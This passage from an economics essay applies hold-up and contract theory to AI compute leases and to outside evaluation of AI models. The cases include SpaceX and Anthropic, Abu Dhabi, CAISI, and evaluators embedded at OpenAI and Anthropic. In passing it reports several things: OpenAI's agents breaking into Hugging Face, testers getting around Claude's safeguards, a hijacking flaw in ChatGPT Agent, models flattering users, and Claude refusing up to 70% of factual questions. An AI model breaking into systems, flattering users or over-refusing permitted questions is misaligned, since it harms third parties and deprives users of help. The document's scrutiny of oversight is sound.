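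In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson compared investments like these to an exchange of hostages. The exchange works only if both sides give something up at about the same time. If B specialises in January and A is due to follow in June, A has five months to demand better terms. Two sides that spend the same amount can also stand to lose different amounts. If A spends 30 on standard chips and B spends 30 on porting code, A can recover most of its money and B almost none.

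A party can limit its exposure by investing in small steps. Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder showed in *A Solution to the Hold-Up Problem Involving Gradual Investment* (2004) that a party can invest a little, wait for its partner to reimburse it, and then invest a little more. If the partner fails to pay, the investor stops and loses only what it invested in that step. There must always be another step worth having, because a partner who knew which step was the last would refuse to pay for it.

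Mutual dependence also has a drawback, because it makes an arrangement harder to leave when it loses value. Suppose new technology cuts the cluster's value from 100 to 40. If A and B had kept their outside options, they would separate and make 50 between them. If both have specialised, they can make only 10 apart, so they stay together for 40.

### Ownership, long terms and prepayment

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued for solving hold-up through ownership in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If B owns the cluster, A cannot shut B out of it, so B keeps more of the return on its own investment. But A then has less reason to invest in the cluster. The party whose effort matters most, and is hardest to write into a contract, should therefore own the asset. If the tenant's code creates most of the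 value, the tenant should own the machines, or at least control them.

A long contract at a fixed price can have the same effect without a sale. Suppose B pays A 55 whatever happens, and a court would enforce this. B then keeps the whole extra 50 from its investment, so it spends the 30. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow found evidence that companies use long contracts this way. He studied nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electricity companies. Where a power station was built beside a mine and would have been expensive to supply from anywhere else, the companies signed much longer contracts than others did.

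Fixed prices are harder to sustain when the market moves as fast as it did in 2026. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the data firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A host that had fixed its price at 100 for several years could then have charged a new tenant 160, and would have had good reason to try to get out of the contract. Brokers also described AI startups that had rented more capacity than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A tenant in that position would want to negotiate a lower price.

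Cloud providers have responded to the shortage by asking for multi-year contracts with upfront payments, often as high as 30%, Hindustan Times reported. Some also require startups to find a guarantor. An upfront payment acts partly as a bond, since a tenant that walks away loses it, and this protects a host that has to build before it can collect rent. But it exposes the tenant if the host delivers late. Arcee, a startup that makes open-source models, had secured capital and computing capacity from one infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule. A tenant that has paid 30% upfront to such a host may have to accept worse terms to get its machines.

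### Option contracts

Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt found a more precise remedy in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1995). They kept most of Hart and Moore's model but assumed that a court could verify whether the seller had delivered. A contract can then give the seller the right, but not the obligation, to deliver at a fixed price.

For example, suppose B wants A to run a training job that is worth 100 to B, or 150 if B first spends 30 on adapting its software. The job costs A 20 in normal conditions and 80 when electricity is scarce, and each is equally likely. By spending 8 on its own power supply, A can cut the chance of scarcity from a half to a quarter, which saves 15 on average. If they invest first and then split the gains equally, B gets back only 25 of its 30 and A only 7.5 of its 8, so neither invests.

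Now suppose they agree in advance that A may run the job for 70. In normal conditions A does so and earns 50. When electricity is scarce, A would refuse to run it for 70, so B raises its offer to 80 and A breaks even. B's adaptation does not affect the price in either case, so B keeps the full 50 and makes the investment. A earns 50 more in normal conditions than during scarcity, so cutting the chance of scarcity by 25 percentage points is worth 12.5 to it, and it spends the 8.

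The solution depends on B making the final offer during an electricity shortage. If A and B instead split the gains during a shortage, A would get 35. Avoiding a shortage would then be worth only 3.75 to A, so A would not spend the 8.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey dealt with this in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994) with a contract that fixes an amount of trade either party can insist on. The contract also gives one party all the bargaining power in any later talks, for instance by penalising the other for delay. That party keeps everything gained in the talks, so it has the right incentive to invest. The parties set the fixed amount of trade at a level that gives the other party the right incentive too.

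The remedies work when each party's investment mainly improves its own side of the exchange. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch found in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999) that if the investment mainly benefits the partner, and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, no contract does better than having none. For instance, if B's engineers wrote software that cut A's electricity bill, A would keep the savings under the option contract above.

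None of these papers is about AI. Their remedies should work fairly well for a commercial lease of computing capacity, because usage logs would normally show whether the host had supplied the machines. But states sharing a cluster under a memorandum of understanding would have no court to enforce the option.

### Investing before a treaty is reopened

Bård Harstad applied the same reasoning to states in two papers on climate agreements. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016), countries invest in clean technology and negotiate limits on their emissions. A country with many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more in the next round. Countries foresee this and build fewer wind farms. If the agreements are short, the lost investment can leave every country worse off than with no agreement.

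Long agreements help because a country that invests early keeps the benefit until the next negotiation, but investment still falls as that date approaches. Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) describes a solution that relies on renegotiation. The countries commit to limits stricter than they actually want. Each invests heavily, because a country without clean technology would find the strict limits very expensive and would have to bargain from a weak position. They then agree to relax the limits before these take effect. In the model, this produces the right amount of investment even though everyone knows from the start that the limits will be relaxed.

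Members of a shared AI project could try something similar, though this is an inference from Harstad's work. They could promise to contribute more power and data-centre space by 2030 than the project is likely to need, then reduce the targets together once they had built most of that capacity. This would work only if members believed they would have to meet the original targets if the talks failed. If nobody could enforce those targets, a member could build nothing and wait for the others to relax them.

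### Roads, water and laboratory experiments

J. Luis Guasch collected the largest body of evidence on renegotiation after the money is spent. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004) examines more than 1,000 contracts under which Latin American and Caribbean governments let companies build or run infrastructure, from the mid-1980s to 2000. The parties renegotiated about 30% of them, counting only substantial changes and excluding price adjustments already scheduled in the contracts. They renegotiated 74% of water contracts and 55% of transport contracts, but only about 10% of electricity contracts. The first renegotiation came after an average of 2.2 years, though the contracts often ran for 20 or 30 years.

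Companies requested 61% of the renegotiations and governments 26%, with both sides asking for the rest, even though the companies' investment in pipes and roads might have let governments demand better terms. Prices to users rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%. In 69% of cases, the company won more time to make the investments it had promised. Guasch thought that many companies had bid unrealistically low to win the contract because they expected to improve the terms later. A government could hardly let the water supply fail, and finding a new operator would have been slow and embarrassing.

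A sunk investment therefore weakens the party that made it only if the other party could manage better without the agreement than the investor could. A state that moved its public services onto one company's AI cluster might be in the same position as those governments, even if the company had paid for the buildings.

Guasch also found that the parties renegotiated 17% of the contracts where a regulator already existed and 61% of those where none did. Regulators were not assigned at random, and the countries that had set them up probably differed in other ways. Some renegotiations were sensible responses to recessions and currency crises, so the figures do not measure opportunism alone.

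Laboratory experiments avoid the first of these problems by assigning people to different contracts at random. Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz ran one with 960 participants, described in *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2011). One participant could make an investment that benefited only the other, and the pair could renegotiate. Che and Hausch had found contracts to be worthless in this case, but option contracts increased investment significantly. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that people treat an agreed price as a reference point for what is fair, so they are less willing to haggle over it later.

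Promises can help too. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson let participants send each other messages. Investors relied about as much on their partners' promises to divide the gains fairly as on their own threats to reject a poor offer, and the promises proved more credible. Both experiments involved small sums and participants who didn't answer to shareholders, so fairness may well have a smaller effect between laboratories.

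### SpaceX and Anthropic

A 2026 agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic seems, at first sight, to invite hold-up. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Willison (2026) reproduced the terms from SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 20 May before selling shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount in May and June while SpaceX brought the machines into service. Either party could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

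Eight days later, Elon Musk gave a different account. He called the agreement a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to NDTV (2026), and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". He added that SpaceX might need the machines back if computing became very scarce, but would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* noted that the May filing did not mention a six-month lease.

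SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June largely reconciled the two accounts. It added that neither party could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. With 90 days' notice after that, the deal had to last at least six months, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* explains. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, so at most about a sixth of the $45 billion was guaranteed.

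The press also reported that SpaceX has the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The termination passages that the two companies filed cover only notice periods, so this right remains unconfirmed.

The 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended on about 2 November. By then the companies had enlarged the agreement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the terms from both companies' filings side by side.

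| | SpaceX's June prospectus | Anthropic's October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody leaves | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under separate contracts |
| Notice required | 90 days | 90 days |

The larger total is no more guaranteed than the first. SpaceX would receive about $22 billion for seven months at the full rate, from December 2026 to the end of June 2027, which is less than a fifth of the maximum. By mid-November, nobody had reported a notice of cancellation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

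The changes fit the theory in that the companies extended the period in which neither could leave as the amount at stake grew. But the changes do not show whether either side held up the other. The monthly payment rose about two and a half times, but the reported October terms do not include the number of chips, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase was due to a higher price.

Anthropic is exposed mainly because moving would be expensive. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If SpaceX threatened to cancel the original agreement with two years left, and Anthropic could rent equivalent machines elsewhere at the same price, Anthropic would pay up to the cost of moving to stay. Spread over those two years, that is about $125 million to $208 million a month, or 10% to 17% on top of the rent.

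SpaceX could ask for far more in a shortage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested on a podcast in November that it could cancel and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应 SpaceX 与 Anthropic 算力协议*. He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the building of data centres. Most of that increase would come from the shortage, which any tenant would face, rather than from hold-up in the strict sense. But a price fixed until 2029 gives Anthropic little protection when SpaceX can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice.

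Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if computing became cheap and plentiful. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

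SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. It had an interest in saying so because, as Cape Fear Advisors explained, it would have had to publish the contracts if its business had depended substantially on them. It is somewhat doubtful that SpaceX could easily use the capacity for its own models, because it has had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites, but finding other customers is plausible while chips are scarce.

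Anthropic has different terms with its other suppliers. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, Infobae reported. In September, Reuters found from an earlier confidential prospectus that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. These contracts make it harder for SpaceX to cut Anthropic off completely, but they leave Anthropic with large bills if demand falls. Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that others operate for it, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes. This moves it closer to Grossman and Hart's remedy, because an operator that controls only the building has less leverage over Anthropic.

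The difference in terms may partly reflect how easily each side can switch partners. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with chips of their own design, and code tuned for those chips is harder to move to another supplier than code for SpaceX's Nvidia machines. Microsoft's contract also covers Nvidia machines, so chip design cannot fully explain the difference. Suppliers that borrow to build new data centres also need dependable tenants, whereas SpaceX had already built Colossus 1.

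The agreement's first real test comes in January 2027, when one of the two contracts becomes cancellable. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated in November and suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

States can face a similar problem when one supplies the site and another controls the chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, but Nvidia needed American export licences to send its chips there. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

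Construction started while the licences were still pending. American officials held them up for months, partly because they wanted firmer Emirati investment commitments first. The first licences came in October 2025, and the following month the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Investment in the United States had been part of the original bargain, so pressing for firmer commitments was not clearly a renegotiation. But the Emirates had little leverage over the timing of that investment once they had started constructing buildings that were of little use without the chips.

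Each delivery reduces the United States' leverage, because it cannot easily recover chips already in Abu Dhabi, though it can refuse to license the next batch. Releasing chips in batches as the Emirati investments arrive therefore limits what either side has at risk, much as investing in small steps does in Pitchford and Snyder's model.

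## What changes when the thing shared is evaluation

Parties that share computing capacity bargain mainly over quantities, prices and dates. Money matters much less in joint evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, is taking no payment for the six weeks its staff will spend inside OpenAI from early December 2026, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI is covering only computing, equipment and desk space. The two sides negotiated over how much Transluce could see and how much of that it could publish.

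### What the parties bargain over

The parties have to settle which models the evaluator may test, and when. A laboratory gives up little by offering a model that is already public. Testing an unreleased model is more useful because the laboratory can still fix it or hold it back. But early access often means access to an unfinished model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and a finding about a checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

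A test with a model's safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user could get it to do, while a test with them off shows what it could do for someone who had found a way around them. NIST said developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the laboratory has good reason to ask for tight security in return.

The parties also have to decide who chooses the tests. A laboratory that chooses them can steer the evaluator away from weak points, while an evaluator that chooses them may ask for things the laboratory regards as trade secrets. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a compromise in which Transluce can request more access as it goes and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

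The evaluator might report its results to the laboratory's engineers, its board, a government or the public. The parties could also agree that a bad result would delay a release, but NIST described nothing that strong in CAISI's agreements, only information-sharing that drives "voluntary product improvements". If the parties haven't agreed on a consequence for a bad result, publication is often the only pressure an evaluator can apply, which helps explain why laboratories and evaluators argue about publication so much.

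Anthropic gives outside evaluators more freedom to publish when they have broader access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators with narrow access need Anthropic's approval to publish, and those with broader access do not, though Anthropic can still require redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting with narrow access, and Anthropic will consider giving it more after its first review. This resembles investing in small steps, since Anthropic risks a little information at a time while it learns whether it can trust the evaluator.

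### The disadvantage of disclosing first

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Both sides of a joint evaluation face this problem. Once a laboratory has explained how it trained a model, it cannot take the explanation back if the evaluator asks for more. If the evaluator shows its tests in advance, the laboratory can train the model to pass them.

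Suppose laboratories A and B have each found weaknesses in the other's models. Each set of findings is worth 12 to the laboratory that receives it, but the sender loses 4 because the findings reveal something about how it tests. If both disclose, each gains 8. But if A discloses first, B already has its 12 and can avoid losing 4 by sending nothing back, which leaves A 4 worse off than if it had disclosed nothing. A should go first only if it expects enough further exchanges, because B would then give up 8 in each later round to avoid losing 4 now. If they expect no further rounds, they need to exchange their findings simultaneously.

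Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this in summer 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and both published their results on 27 August. All the models were already public, so neither company had to show the other an unreleased product.

In Anthropic's tests, Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous requests, and nearly all the models sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

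Anthropic published a result that made a competitor look good, which counts in the exercise's favour. The stakes were low, however, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier and the results revealed little about the product it was then promoting. The stronger reason to repeat the exercise is that the two companies look for different things. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's argument that no single team could think of all the useful tests. No second round has become public.

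The two companies also kept testing separate from a commercial dispute. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would continue to provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

### Evaluators that want to be invited back

An evaluator that depends on continued access has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose it values each year inside a laboratory at 4 units and hopes for five more years, worth 20 units in total. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that access by 30 percentage points, the expected loss from publishing it is 0.3 × 20 = 6 units. The evaluator will soften the report unless candour is worth more than 6 units to it, whether for its reputation or its conscience.

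Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

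AI laboratories also choose their own evaluators. Some evaluators refuse payment, but this removes only part of the conflict of interest, because they still need access from the laboratories. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and rules out evaluators that hold equity in Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced models, is the best case to examine because it has reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly. In October 2025, it judged that the redactions in an Anthropic risk report were justified on balance (METR 2025). A year later, it had much deeper access and wrote its own report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had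 found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR put this at the top of its report, which an evaluator trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. But an evaluator can also make concessions earlier, when the parties decide what it will study. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's current work there is narrower than METR had proposed. METR may have thought that a narrow assessment was better than none, but outsiders can't easily tell that from leniency.

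### When a result reopens the bargain

A test result can also change what each party could get elsewhere. Return to the cluster that is worth 100 a year to A and B together, and suppose they also test each other's models. Their agreement is a memorandum, so either can reopen the terms at any time, and each would earn its outside option during a deadlock. A's outside option of 30 depends on finding other partners for its model. B now tests that model. A good result would raise A's outside option to 50, and a bad one would cut it to 10. Nash's rule then gives these divisions:

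| What outsiders learn | A's outside option | Surplus | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 50 | A 55, B 45 |
| The result is good | 50 | 30 | A 65, B 35 |
| The result is bad | 10 | 70 | A 45, B 55 |

After a bad result, B can demand 10 more a year even though the cluster works as before, and after a good result A can demand the same increase. If the two results are equally likely, A expects 55 on average, the same as without a test.

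Now suppose A can veto publication. It publishes a good result and gets 65. It hides a bad one and gets 55, provided outsiders never learn that there was a test. Its average rises to 60, so A gains 5 a year from the veto and B loses the same amount. If outsiders know about the test and the veto, they will suspect that A is hiding something if it publishes nothing. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers who expect a seller to reveal good news will treat silence as bad news. A would then get 45 whether or not it published the bad result.

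This is why the right to announce that a laboratory has withheld something, though seemingly minor, can be very useful to an evaluator. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models act against their developers' intentions, called OpenAI's agreement to such a right essential. The right is less useful when a laboratory has many possible reasons for redacting. If the laboratory removes trade secrets from every report, for example, readers learn little from any one redaction.

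The events of summer 2026 are a rough real-world parallel. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site, at first for two days and eventually for six. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The incident had presumably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse scrutiny. Anthropic's earlier pledge probably had a similar effect, and the two effects are hard to separate.

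### CAISI, 2024 to 2026

CAISI's agreements show what happens when one party changes its aims. The office signed its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under President Biden. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, then published the findings. The American testers got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic still released the model, which the voluntary arrangement allowed.

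In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and directed it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to its work on national security and Chinese models. The office continued testing, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety towards faster AI development.

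The voluntary arrangement could still produce quick results. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. But it had every reason to, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that called for delaying a major release.

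CAISI announced the renegotiation on 5 May 2026 alongside agreements with three new partners, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk reported. The texts of the agreements are not public, but NIST's two announcements allow a partial comparison.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release, assessment afterwards |
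| Stated purpose | Evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and reducing those risks | National security, product improvement, and understanding AI capabilities and international competition |
| Other participants | The British institute, in giving feedback | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Frequent |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
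| Right to publish results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consequences of a bad result | Feedback on possible improvements | Voluntary improvements |

The comparison suggests a shift from general safety towards national security, and from a British partner towards other American agencies, but it does not prove that the terms changed in the same way. CAISI may have tested models with reduced safeguards from the beginning, for instance, and may still work with the British under the new terms. NIST did not disclose when the talks took place, what either company resisted, or what the companies received in return. They may have benefited from CAISI becoming the industry's main government contact for testing, which could spare them separate demands from several agencies.

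The additional signatories probably strengthened CAISI's position. If one partner withdrew, CAISI would now lose one of five instead of one of two. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased, and the companies could not take back what it had learned.

The people who see the results can change without any amendment to the agreement. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the U.S. center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). A company that shared a model with technical specialists in the Commerce Department might have negotiated different terms if it had expected political staff to hear the findings.

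### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits.

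Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR had proposed its own conditions the day before, including private interviews with staff. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. METR's report on Anthropic's research followed within three weeks.

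OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reported that METR will look at alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

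| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
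| Other limits on publication | No company veto over findings | Claims from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

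Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

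METR's case suggests that the difference in terms comes mainly from the laboratories. METR obtained broad access at one company but a narrower assessment than it wanted at OpenAI. Its skills and reputation can hardly explain the difference, although it might still get more from OpenAI after a successful pilot. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow their pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

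The Accord may have made the narrower terms easier to defend, because a company that has made a strong promise on its own can fall back on a weaker one that all its rivals share. OpenAI presented its programme as support for its Accord commitments but left out Altman's stronger pledge, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but a company could presumably meet the first one by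 hiring an auditor who has only six weeks and a short list of documents.

### Testing among allies

Governments have found joint testing easiest when they did not have to negotiate access to the models. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. The next, in early 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and anyone could download those models too. Another exercise that year examined how AI agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity tasks.

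These exercises mainly tested whether the institutes would get the same results from the same tests, and the institutes often found that small differences in translation or set-up mattered. This is useful groundwork, but it provides little evidence about whether ten governments could agree on who sees the results for an unreleased American model. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits this technical role.

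The United States and Britain tried to go further on their own. Their Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, a non-binding memorandum, promised closer work between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but its operation depended on progress in a separate trade deal. In December the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal out of frustration with British trade barriers, including rules on food and industrial goods. It is unclear whether the suspension stopped any testing, but it exposed a risk that when testing is part of a wider bargain, a dispute about food standards can hold up work on AI safety.

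American control over the companies mattered more. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) mentions this restriction only briefly. On its face, it would have covered the British institute's staff, but it is uncertain whether they lost any tests because of it.

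The administration's September request had a clearer effect. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked that new models be withheld from the British until the US government had tested them. An administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the British its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one.

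The British institute had little to bargain with. Laboratories give it early access voluntarily, and if they stop, it can only wait and test the public version. It has money and expertise, though, which may be why access resumed so soon. After the October reversal, companies could again share models early "without running afoul" of the administration, as The Straits Times put it. The phrase suggests that a request alone had been enough to stop the sharing because the companies did not want to displease their own government.

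### The United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China described a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Neither description included testing each other's models.

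Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The broadcaster VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

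The 19 November meeting appears to have settled nothing about exchanging testing methods. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In China's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and the White House had not published its own account when CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day.

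Sharing methods should be easier than sharing models, because each side can apply what it learns privately and neither has to admit a weakness. But the side with better tests gives away more, and tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons can themselves contain dangerous knowledge. The two governments could therefore start with general guidance on how to run a test, then move to actual test questions if that went well. Even then, neither could easily prove to the other that a reported result was authentic.

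Other disputes may hinder talks on AI safety first. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres in third countries. Guo Shan, a partner at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of such talks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

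## Punishments that the parties would not bargain away

If the United States and China exchanged testing methods and one of them then stopped sending its own, the other could not sue and could only stop sending in return. That threat may deter a breach if both expect many more exchanges, but the injured side must also want to carry it out after the breach. Economists have worked out when it would, mostly with price-fixing firms and environmental treaties in mind, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

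### Repetition instead of a court

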